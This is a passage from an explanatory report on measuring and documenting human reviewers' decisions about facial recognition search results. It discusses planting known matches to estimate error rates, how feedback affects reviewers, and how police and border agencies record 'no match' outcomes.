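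A large passport office could do this with little extra work. If reviewers chose somebody from about 10% of the planted lists, the office would need nearly 400 planted lists to measure that rate to within three percentage points. The 24 officers in White and colleagues' study would review about 29,000 lists in 20 working days, so the planted lists would make up little more than 1% of a month's work. A police department that runs nine searches a year could not collect enough results and would have to pool them with other departments or test its reviewers separately.

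Planted matches could change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. If 1 in 400 real lists contains a match and the office adds one planted match per 100 lists, matches become about five times as common. Reviewers who notice may become more willing to pick a candidate, and so make more false identifications on the real lists. Planted lists without a match avoid this problem because the great majority of real lists don't contain one either.

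The experiment closest to planting matches suggests that the effect would be small. Papesh and colleagues interrupted tests in which mismatches were rare with short blocks in which they were common. Most of these blocks did not make people more willing to report a mismatch. A block of 18 pairs produced a slight shift, but it had disappeared by the last 50 pairs of the test. This suggests that planting a few matches might do little to keep reviewers alert, but also would not cause many extra false identifications. Because the experiment made mismatches rare rather than matches, confirming either conclusion would require a trial with real search reviewers.

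An agency would also have to decide when to tell reviewers their results. If reviewers got feedback after every planted list, they would learn how rare matches are, in addition to anything they learned about faces. A monthly summary might have a weaker effect on their sense of how rare matches are. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback given after a block of trials, but all the evidence on this came from one publication.

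### Reporting that nobody matches

Official guidance covers possible matches in more detail than what to do when there is no match. The Home Office requires a trained user and an investigating officer to assess by eye every potential match from the UK's national system. They must treat the result as intelligence rather than evidence, and look for corroboration before acting on it. In the Home Office's published summary, an operator who confirms a match passes the image to the investigating officer, but the summary includes no equivalent step for an operator who rejects every face.

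In their best practices, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security advise police to review the top candidates manually before focusing on one, and to use the result only as a lead. According to Yuen, examiners using the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's method first decide whether the image is good enough to compare. This lets them stop before looking for the best of several bad matches.

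Border checks have a clearer procedure for when no match is found. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the US system for travellers returns either "match" or "no match", and after a "no match" an official checks the person's identity manually. The official can do this because the traveller is present and can show documents. A detective with only a still from a shop camera can't make that check, and may be tempted to run another search or look further down the list of candidates.

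Police in Detroit and New York have recorded "no match" results. Such a result is useful only if it stays in the case file, so that anyone who sees a later match knows about the earlier rejection. The report should state the gallery, the date, the threshold and the number of faces the reviewer examined, because the finding covers only those faces.

The Michigan examiner wrote reports only on comparisons that produced a lead. If an agency's reviewers all do this, it cannot count how often they reject every candidate, so it cannot tell whether a new layout, threshold or instruction has made them do so more often.
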